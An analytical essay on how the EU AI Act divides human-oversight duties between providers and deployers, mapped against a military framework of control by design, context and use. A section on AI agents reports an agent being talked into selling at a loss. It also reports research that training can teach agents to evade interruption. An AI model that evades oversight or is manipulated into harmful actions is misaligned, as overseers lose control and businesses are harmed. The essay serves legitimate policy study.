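*Article 72* of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. *Recital 155* says this is meant to help providers improve their systems and correct faults in time. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Article 26 obliges the deployer to report risks and serious incidents, but otherwise to inform the provider only "where relevant". This wording does not clearly require a bank that deploys a system to send routine performance figures. If the system slowly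 becomes less accurate for applicants under 25, the bank may hold the evidence without noticing, and the provider may never see it.

The parties can close this gap in their contract. This will be harder when the deployer is a police force, because the provider's monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

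### When the deployer becomes the provider

Duties can also change hands after the sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

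Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. In the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in this assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the intended purpose the provider assessed.

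In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes a hypothetical retailer with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the tool to pick employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, which makes the retailer a provider. The paper is part of a CERRE series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

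Smaller changes are harder to classify. For example, the retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist with settings that the vendor supplied. Schnurr does not settle these cases, because much depends on what the vendor's assessment covered. Vendors therefore have what Schnurr calls a strategic choice. A vendor that assesses its system broadly does more work at the start, but its customers can change more without a new assessment. If the vendor assesses it narrowly, more of that work may fall to the customers, so buyers have good reason to ask how broad the assessment was.

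On a literal reading of the Act, the bank that scores mortgage applicants with a consumer-loan tool remains a deployer that is ignoring the provider's instructions, and it does not acquire the provider's duty to test the tool on mortgage applicants. The rule on changing a system's purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and this one was. The rule on substantial modification requires a change to the system, and the bank may have changed nothing except whose applications it feeds in. Schnurr would presume that a move from one use listed in Annex III to another is substantial, but finds it unclear whether an expansion within a single listed use is, and both kinds of loan fall under creditworthiness.

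When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new one. Since the Omnibus, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty to help does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the maker of a general-purpose chatbot puts such a clause in its terms and a bank builds a scoring tool on the chatbot anyway, the bank takes on the provider's duties without a right to this help. It then depends on what it can get from the maker in a written agreement.

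Another case from Schnurr is hard to assign to any party. A hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases an update that it had planned and declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. It shifts the risk estimates, and the ward alarms become less reliable even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed. Only the hospital can see both systems working, but its duty under Article 26(1) is to follow each system's separate instructions. Article 72 does require providers to analyse interaction with other AI systems "where relevant", which helps if they know what else the hospital runs.

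### When the instructions are silent, vague or too strict

If the instructions leave out oversight measures, the provider has breached Article 13. The bank still has to assign competent overseers, but Article 26(1) gives it no measures to follow. The omission also weakens its monitoring duty, because Article 26(5) requires it to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". The bank may comply fully with the instructions while its overseers do not know what to look for. Unless the bank fills the gap voluntarily, a market surveillance authority has to notice it and pursue the provider.

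Vague instructions are probably more likely, since they look compliant. Suppose the company writes that "appropriate human review should take place". The bank could satisfy this with a loan officer who spends five seconds on each score. If the refusals turn out to be wrong, the company can say it called for review, and the bank can say it carried one out. The company may be in breach of Article 13, which requires the information to be clear and complete, but the Act does not specify how detailed an oversight measure has to be. The technical standard on human oversight could specify this once the standards bodies finish it.

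Instructions can also be too strict. A provider might require a senior credit analyst to recalculate every score by hand before anyone relies on it. A bank would have no reason to use the tool if it followed this instruction, and would breach Article 26(1) if it didn't. The provider could then point to its warning, so the instruction would shift the risk to the bank without making any applicant safer.

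The Act has some defences against this. A measure for the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and recalculating every score hardly qualifies. Article 14(2) extends the aim of oversight to foreseeable misuse, and a provider can easily foresee that busy staff will skip an impossible step. Article 9 is weaker. It requires the provider to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but paragraph 2(d) requires measures only against the risks identified under point (a), which concerns use in line with the intended purpose. Under a literal reading, a provider benefits from describing the intended purpose narrowly. Paragraph 5 refers more broadly to risks "identified and evaluated", so a court could well reject that reading. The bank's practical defence is to read the instructions before signing and refuse measures it cannot carry out.

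### The product-safety order beside the weapons framework

The Act has its own way of arranging safety measures. Under Article 9(5), the provider must:

1. eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
2. where appropriate, mitigate and control the risks that it cannot eliminate;
3. give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

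The order comes from product safety law, and Nannini and colleagues place the whole Act in that tradition. EU machinery rules have long followed this order. Under them, the maker of a saw first tries to design it so that nobody can touch the blade, then adds a guard, and only then prints a warning.

The weapons framework does not rank its three kinds of control, and each can compensate for the others. This helps an army adapt to changing conditions, but a designer could also use it to justify leaving a fault in the system for a supervisor to catch. Article 9(5) rules this out wherever a technical remedy is feasible. It also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", so the provider must record its view of that risk. Under the weapons framework, the test is instead whether the user can be reasonably certain of the effects.

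But the product-safety order almost entirely obscures control by context. Article 9(5) mentions the surroundings only as the "presumable context" of use, which the provider must consider when choosing its measures, and no one is told to arrange them. Article 9(3) also excludes from the provider's risk management any risk that only a change in the surroundings could reduce. The weapons framework would put that risk under its own heading, control by context.

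The order also suits a saw better than a credit-scoring system. The person who reads the warning on a saw is the one who could be injured. A loan applicant never sees the instructions for use, and the loan officer who does see them loses nothing if the score is wrong. Informing the user is therefore a weaker safeguard for credit scoring than for a saw. A weapon also endangers people other than its user, and in the weapons framework, being well informed is only a precondition for the user's judgement.

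A mapping needs both schemes. Article 9(5) sets out how much the provider must do to address a risk before leaving it to another party, and the weapons framework sets out what that party would then have to do.

### The grid

The grid below has a row for each kind of control in each phase. A party appears in a row only if an article of the Act obliges it to do something there, not merely because it could or sensibly would. Both parties can appear in one row, as when a provider identifies an oversight measure and a deployer carries it out. A separate column lists what the Act requires an overseer to be able to do, although the legal duty always falls on the provider or the deployer. If a deployer becomes a provider under Article 25, it takes on the entries in the provider's column.

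An empty cell is not necessarily a gap. Nobody expects a bank to have duties while the software company is still writing the code. A row is more worrying if neither party has a duty, or if the only duty is to follow instructions that may not cover the issue.

| Kind of control | Phase | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control by design** | Design | | | |
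| | Deployment | | | |
| | Use | | | |
| **Control by context** | Design | | | |
| | Deployment | | | |
| | Use | | | |
| **Control in use** | Design | | | |
| | Deployment | | | |
| | Use | | | |

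## Control by design: what the provider must build in and prove

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is addressed to the provider. Its first paragraph belongs in the top rows of the grid because it requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Most of the article's other requirements belong further down the grid, under control in use.

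### Five abilities, all for the overseer

Paragraph 4, in the European Commission's published text, lists what a system must enable its overseers to do. A loan officer who oversees a credit-scoring tool must be able to:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret a score correctly, for instance with a display of the factors that lowered it;
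- decide not to use the tool for a particular applicant, or disregard, override or reverse its score;
- intervene in the tool's operation, or stop it in a safe state.

Each of these five measures equips a person. A scoring tool could offer all of them and still score anyone, for any amount, for ten years. In the weapons framework, they are preparations that engineers make for control in use, whereas design controls mainly restrict the weapon itself. The safe state in the last item resembles one design control, the fail-safe, but a person has to trigger it.

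### Looking for limits on the system itself

The Act's closest match to control by design is a passage in its preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces. Under this passage, oversight measures should guarantee, "where appropriate", that a system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". In the scoring tool, such a constraint could be a €50,000 ceiling on loans that the software cannot raise.

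A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own, and Article 14 does not repeat the phrase. A court could still use the recital to interpret "effectively", since people can hardly oversee a system that lifts its own limits. Until a court does so, a provider that fails to build in limits the system cannot lift has not clearly breached Article 14.

Articles 9 and 15 are binding. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The software company might decide that its tool may refuse at most 8% of applicants who would have repaid, and then test whether it stays within that limit. The company chooses both the metric and the threshold, but they must suit the system's intended purpose.

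Article 9 can also make a limit mandatory. If the company finds in its analysis that the tool is unreliable for large loans, it may have to build in the ceiling, because Article 9 puts design measures before warnings. This depends on the company finding the risk.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans only as one way to achieve robustness. Recital 75, which is not binding, describes such a plan as a mechanism that interrupts the system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries, much like a weapon that shuts down when it leaves its permitted area.

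The Act has no equivalent for duration. No article requires a high-risk system to have a time limit after which someone must decide whether to switch it on again.

### What the qualifiers leave to the provider

The provider must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible". The phrase does not mention cost, so expense alone should not be an excuse, but the provider's engineers are the first to judge what is feasible. Suppose the provider's model combines 900 variables and the provider reports that it cannot faithfully explain each score, though a simpler model might make this possible. The Act leaves open whether feasibility depends on the model the provider chose or on the models it could have chosen. A provider that has already built the complicated model will presumably prefer the first reading.

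The words "as appropriate and proportionate" apply to all five abilities and allow the company to take cost into account. The company could reasonably argue that a tool that scores one application at a time needs no elaborate stop function, because the loan officer can ignore the score. It could use the same words, less convincingly, to justify leaving out fault monitoring that small banks do not want to pay for.

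Neither qualifier appears in paragraph 1, so a system that nobody can effectively oversee fails Article 14 even if the provider had a defensible reason for each thing it left out. The provider can choose how to make effective oversight possible, but it must make it possible. The protection this gives depends on what "effectively" means, which the Act does not define.

The design entries in the grid now look like this:

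| Kind of control | Phase | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control by design** | Design | Reduce risks through design and test before sale (Article 9); achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | None | Nothing specified |
| | Deployment | Describe the built-in oversight measures in the instructions (Article 13) | Follow the instructions, including any on settings (Article 26(1)) | Nothing specified |
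| | Use | Keep performance consistent (Article 15); collect and analyse data on it (Article 72) | None specific to built-in limits | Nothing specified |
| **Control in use** | Design | Make effective oversight possible and support the five abilities (Article 14) | None | Understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override and stop |

The duties under control by design require results, such as acceptable risk or robustness. Limiting scope or duration is one way to achieve these results, but none of the duties specifies such a limit.

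### Who checks the design before sale

According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), either the provider or a notified body carries out the conformity assessment, and the provider then declares conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. A notified body is an independent assessment organisation approved by a national authority.

For most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, Article 43 leaves the conformity assessment to the provider alone. The provider checks its system against its own documentation, and no outsider has to see either before the first sale. An authority can demand the documentation later. Products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I mostly follow the assessment procedures in those laws, so a surgical robot still goes to a notified body.

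Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, to all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. If the standard on human oversight is still missing in December 2027, outside checks on biometric systems will be more common than legislators probably expected.

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Using one is voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. If the scoring tool complied with such a standard, an authority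 that considered it impossible to oversee would first have to rebut that presumption, and the standard's details may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14.

### The draft standard on human oversight

EN 18286, the published standard on quality management, has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider runs its organisation, and a well-run provider can still build an AI system that is hard to oversee.

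Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. A single standard once covered it together with logging and transparency, but by July 2026 the Luxembourg government's overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed the three as separate parts. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August and was open for public comment until 7 October.

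Those comments may not affect the first version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which a draft needs no formal vote if the public consultation result is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts, with a target of late 2026. If the oversight draft is one of them, providers could be relying on a text with known faults that would not be corrected until the second edition.

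DIN publishes the draft's table of contents, which gives a fair idea of the approach. The provider identifies risk scenarios and the time available to react, then selects and documents measures. These fall into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, how much risk may remain when a measure is left to the deployer, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

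The clause on reaction time would be familiar to a weapons planner. Limits on the system are much rarer in the draft. The clearest is a clause on technically preventing remote biometric identification systems from releasing identifications that nobody has reviewed. The Act already requires two people to verify each match from these systems. The headings for other systems include nothing similar, though the separate standards on risk management and cybersecurity may still set limits on scope.

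According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI's page on the draft, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is not specific to any sector, so the same text has to work for both a scoring tool and a surgical robot.

A complainant has also objected that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes of the committee responsible for drafting the standards. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to improve transparency around the bodies that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman called such issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. A person refused a loan, for example, has a stake in what counts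 as effective oversight but cannot easily find out how the committee decided.

### How armies check a new weapon

Armies mostly assess their own weapons too. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. No international body checks these reviews, and states rarely publish them. The AI Act is stricter in this respect, because a company has to keep documentation that an outside authority can inspect.

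The army belongs to the state that will use the weapon, so reviewers can find out where and by whom it will be used, or attach conditions to its use. The software company, by contrast, has to assess its tool for banks it may never visit. Working backwards from the user's needs, as Boulanin and colleagues recommend, is much easier if the user works for the same organisation.

US weapons law also differs from the AI Act on user trials. It defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". No article of the AI Act explicitly requires loan officers to try the scoring tool before it goes on sale. Such a trial is arguably implied, because testing under Article 9 must ensure that a system meets the Act's requirements, which include effective oversight.

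Some military rules also contain the limits that the Act lacks. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of their commanders and operators. A weapon that could not do so had to stop or seek further input from its operator. The department can rewrite this policy without the legislature, so it is easier to change than an EU regulation, but it describes control by design more specifically than anything in Articles 9, 14 or 15.

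### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from checklists to experiments.

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that its overseers have been adequately trained and warned about their tendency to trust the system too much. This is cheap, but it doesn't show that these measures work, since a loan officer who has learned about automation bias may still accept every score. It is also unclear where the list should end, because an auditor could ask about the overseers' qualifications or the length of their shifts too.

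In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should. Langer and colleagues do not estimate the cost, but a hypothetical example shows the work involved. The software company recruits 20 loan officers and gives each 200 scored applications, 10 of which have a deliberately wrong score. At three minutes per application, the officers need a total of 200 hours, and specialists also have to design the study and analyse the results.

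Suppose the officers catch 120 of the 200 wrong scores. Their detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, or more if the officers differ a lot in skill. If they also override 190 of the 3,800 correct scores, which is only 5%, they spoil more scores than they repair, even though the same set-up could easily have passed a checklist.

Langer and colleagues point out that experimental results may not carry over to another setting, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test after software updates or staff changes. Fairness is especially hard to test. Unlike a wrong income figure, a refusal that everyone agrees is unfair cannot be planted by researchers, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

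One proposed solution is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, and then the experiment never takes place. It would be safer to require at least a small experiment for every system whose safety depends heavily on its overseers. A provider can spread the cost across its customers. If 50 banks buy the scoring tool, 200 hours of testing comes to four hours per bank.

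Even then, the provider would have tested its interface on recruits with three minutes per application, so a bank whose staff have thirty seconds would need its own test. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, expects the standards to set criteria for testing whether oversight measures reduce risk, involving people "as required". That wording could make experiments with people routine or leave them optional, depending on who decides when they are required.

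### Agents are harder to describe in advance

To test a system before sale, a provider must be able to describe what the system will do. This is harder for an AI agent, which chooses its own steps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes that systems have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks.

They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These were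 2025 models, so the specific mistakes may be out of date. The more important finding is that success in Anthropic's offices was a poor guide to how the system would perform at the Journal.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of an agent's performance. A credit score can be compared with whether the borrower repaid, but an agent running a shop for a month takes hundreds of connected actions, each of which may look reasonable on its own.

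Agents are also harder to oversee because they can work faster than people can follow and can pass tasks to other agents. An automatic kill-switch does not depend on a person's speed, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that someone has to anticipate and specify the events that trigger it. The trigger is easy to specify for a weapon that must shut down when it leaves a marked area, but much less obvious for an agent that is gradually being talked into bad deals.

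Nannini and colleagues add that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. If an agent gets no reward when an interruption leaves its task unfinished, training can favour behaviour that avoids interruptions. They also worry about drift, where an agent's behaviour changes while it runs, for instance as it accumulates memories. The agent then no longer behaves as it did in the provider's tests. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

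Nannini and colleagues differ from Gardhouse and colleagues, who consider the Act ill-suited to agents. They argue that the Act already covers agents in principle, and that some agents do not meet its requirements. Their reading gives strong protection on paper, but for most Annex III systems the company that built the agent would have to conclude in a self-assessment that its own agent is unlawful, which is a lot to expect of it. The company may not even be an AI firm. Data Protection Report warns that an employer that creates an agent to sift CVs can itself become a provider.

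As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues also point to keeping an agent's permissions to a minimum and enforcing them outside the AI model. For example, if a bank's agent may only read loan applications and draft letters, the payment system rejects any transfer the agent attempts, even if a customer has manipulated the model. This limit is the kind of constraint that Recital 73 describes, because the agent cannot override it.

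They derive it from Article 15, which is binding. In their view, any standard that applies the article's cybersecurity requirement to systems with access to outside tools has to deal with permissions in the system's architecture. If the final cybersecurity standard does this, agents may have firmer limits on their scope than ordinary scoring tools.

### Is this the Act's strongest layer?

There is a good case for control by design. The provider has to do the work before anyone is exposed to the system, and has to document it. One correction to the design protects applicants at every bank that buys the tool, and a built-in ceiling works just as well when staff are tired at the end of the week. The provider's requirements are also far more detailed than the deployer's.

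However, much of that detail concerns tools for a supervisor whom the provider will never meet. The limits that would work without a supervisor are either optional or dependent on the provider's own view of the risks. The layer is strong at identifying a responsible company and making it keep records, but weaker at restricting what a system may do.

Langer and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the standard is too open-ended to enforce. They warn that without concrete standards, virtually any form of oversight could count as compliant, and that a company facing an audit can always justify its choice after the fact as the best one possible.

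Some openness is unavoidable because a surgical robot and a scoring tool cannot share a maximum reaction time. The JRC accepts that standards cannot prescribe oversight measures for every system, but it expects them to specify how providers select, implement and test those measures, with results that others can verify.

This answers the complaint only if a badly designed system can fail the test. A provider could satisfy the draft standard's clause on automation bias by running a test and filing the result. The clause would be much more useful if the provider had to set a minimum detection rate beforehand, justify it, and keep the product off the market until overseers reached it.

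## Control by context: who limits where, when and on whom a system is used

The AI Act refers to context throughout, but few of its articles restrict where, when or on whom anyone may use a system. Some articles use context to decide which systems are high-risk, and others require the provider to describe the setting its system is meant for. Only the few that restrict use resemble the exclusion zone an army declares around a weapon.

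### Context decides which systems are high-risk

Annex III lists uses rather than technologies. Its eight areas range from biometrics to courts and elections, and it covers only the listed uses within each area. A statistical model is high-risk if a company sells it to score loan applicants, but not if the company sells it to predict which customers will buy a new phone.

In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. A provider therefore cannot take a credit-scoring system out of Annex III by having a loan officer check each score. The provider makes this assessment before it sells the system, so the classification depends on the setting it has in mind, even if nobody ever uses the system there.

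Credit scoring shows how fine the distinctions can be. The draft says that a tool that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, and that an owner who backs a company's loan does not count as the person being scored. Sole traders do count as natural persons, even in their business dealings. Yet one of the draft's examples says that a tool scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. It may therefore be unclear which rule applies to a self-employed plumber scored only on business data.

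The final guidelines may settle such points. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026) reports that the Commission has no formal timeline for adopting them but plans to do so before the high-risk rules take effect. Even then they will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The exemption in Article 6(3) covers narrow procedural tasks and systems that improve finished human work, detect departures from past decisions or prepare for an assessment. The Commission reads all of these narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can be exempt, but software that scores applications or labels documents "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules,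 because the Commission would assess linked components, including AI agents, as one system. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) had asked for a narrow reading and wants authorities to monitor how providers use the exemption.

The rules for classifying a system as high-risk can push a provider to write limits on its use. Suppose the maker of a general-purpose chatbot excludes credit scoring in its terms of service, but its brochure shows a bank ranking borrowers with the chatbot. The European Commission would still treat the chatbot as high-risk, because limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties must therefore state which uses it forbids. Those limits mainly determine the provider's own duties. They do not physically prevent a bank from using the chatbot for credit scoring, although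 a bank that does so may become the provider under Article 25.

Article 7 of the Act addresses what makes a setting dangerous. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must look at whether people can realistically opt out, how much more power the deployer has than they do, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. These questions would make sense to an army planner, but in the Act the answers determine only whether a use goes on the list. The Commission points out that high-risk status neither means a use is prohibited nor guarantees that it is lawful.

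### The provider describes the setting

Article 10(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to use training, validation and testing data that take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used. The 2026 amendments left this paragraph unchanged, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke. Article 10(3) adds that the data must be sufficiently representative and have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

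Suppose the software company trains its credit-scoring tool on German borrowers and wants to sell it in Portugal. Portuguese applicants may have different employment contracts, rents and repayment habits. The company has to account for those differences in its data if it names Portugal in the tool's intended purpose, but not if it names only Germany.

The duty applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", so the provider's description of that purpose largely determines which data it needs. This can be reasonable, because a provider that has only German data should say that its tool is for Germany, and a narrow description gives the Portuguese bank fair warning. But Article 10(4) regulates how the provider builds the tool, and the bank still decides whether to use it in Portugal.

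A broad description costs the provider more because it has to find data for every setting it names, but it also brings in more customers. Article 10(4) should make it harder for a provider to claim a large market with a small data set.

### What happens when the setting changes

In a well-known older case, Epic, an American hospital-records software company, supplied hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported in its documentation that the model's accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.83. The figure is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

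*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it.

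The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap, because the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on a hospital's own patients first, advice that makes sense only if the setting affects how well the model works.

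More recent work on other kinds of AI has found similar results. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected real and faked videos, audio recordings and images that were circulating online in 2024 and ran open-source deepfake detectors on them. On the same accuracy measure as Epic's, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on earlier academic test sets.

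A system's results can change with the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave chatbots written medical scenarios. Working alone, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same chatbots identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group without them. A provider that had tested only the chatbots would have missed this problem. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

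These studies do not give a typical size for the drop, because they test different changes (a new hospital, new material and new users). Some systems surely work about as well in a new place as in the old one, but a deployer cannot tell from the provider's figures whether it has bought one of them.

The obvious remedy is for the bank to test the scoring tool on 2,000 of its old loans, whose outcomes it already knows, before using it on new applicants. This would take a few days and would miss only the people the bank had refused in the past. Article 26 does not explicitly require such a test. It requires the deployer to monitor the system once it is running, when the tool is already scoring real people.

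### The limit on input data

Article 26(4) is the most general of the Act's limits on context because it covers every kind of high-risk system. It requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". The scoring tool's input data are the applications, so the bank decides on whom it uses the tool when it chooses which applications to enter. A duty about data can therefore also limit who is affected.

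This applies most clearly to people outside the tool's intended purpose. If the tool is for salaried applicants, a self-employed applicant's tax return is arguably not relevant input, and the bank should send that application to a person instead.

The word "representative" is harder to interpret. A single application cannot be representative, so the word must refer to the applications received over time. Suppose 15% of the people in the company's test data were under 25. The bank then runs a campaign at universities, and for three months 60% of its applicants are under 25. These younger applicants all have salaried part-time jobs and want small loans, so each application is within the intended purpose, but the mix of applicants is very different from the one on which the company measured accuracy. Article 26(4) sets no threshold at which the bank must stop using the system or ask the company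 for advice, and it does not explicitly require the bank to compare the two mixes.

The duty also shrinks when the deployer has less control over the input. If the tool draws its data directly from a credit bureau, the bank can say that it controls little of the input. The bank still chooses whom to look up, so this defence should carry little weight, but an authority would have to make that argument in each case.

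### Limits on police use of facial recognition

The Act comes closest to an exclusion zone in its rules on "real-time" remote biometric identification, which in practice mostly means live facial recognition. Article 5 bans the police from using it in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these objectives:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
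- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the police may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. The country must also have passed a law allowing such use, and some countries may decide not to. That law must set conditions, in particular "temporal, geographic and personal limitations".

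Before each use, the police need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority may grant it only if the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people sought. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

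Suppose a child goes missing near a railway station. A judge could allow the police to run a facial recognition system on the station's cameras until midnight, with that child's photograph as the only one on the watchlist. The judge's order is control by context in the full sense because it fixes the place, the hours and the person sought, and it binds the police however good the software is.

The limit has gaps. The system scans the face of every passenger who walks through the station, so the restriction reduces the number of people exposed but still includes bystanders. The Act sets no maximum number of hours or cameras, leaving both to national law and the judge. The limit also doesn't cover shops or stadiums that scan faces for their own purposes, which fall under data protection law instead.

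The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, but the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 5(2) allows a judge to authorise live facial recognition only if the police have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment "as provided for in Article 27". On a plain reading, the police already need an assessment under Article 27, even though that article does not yet apply to anyone else.

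Searching recorded footage is less restricted. Article 26(10) covers "post-remote" biometric identification, in which the police run the system on images they already have. They need authorisation to search for a particular person who is suspected or convicted of an offence, and they can request it up to 48 hours afterwards. Each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. The article bans untargeted searches, those with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat or a specific missing person.

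The police need no authorisation, however, for the first identification of a potential suspect, provided it rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films a robbery, they can run the robber's face against their database without authorisation, but they need it to trace a robber they can already name through a month of station footage. First identification is probably the more common use, so in practice much of the control comes from the requirement of a specific offence and the record that the police must keep of each search.

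Article 26(10) does not mention time or geography. An investigation into one robbery might justify searching an hour of footage from one street or a month of footage from a whole city, depending on what counts as strictly necessary.

Outside policing, Article 5 contains at least one limit that depends directly on place. It bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In a shop, the same software is usually high-risk but not banned. No judge has to set this limit, and providers may not sell a system for the banned purpose.

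### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 comes closest to making a civilian deployer think about its own surroundings. Before it first uses certain high-risk systems, the deployer has to assess how that use may affect people's fundamental rights. For the bank and its scoring tool, the assessment has to contain:

- a description of the processes in which the bank will use the tool, in line with its intended purpose;
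- the period of time and the frequency of use, for instance from January 2028 onwards, for about 4,000 applications a month;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, such as applicants, their partners and recent immigrants with a short credit history;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- a description of how the bank will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
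- the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

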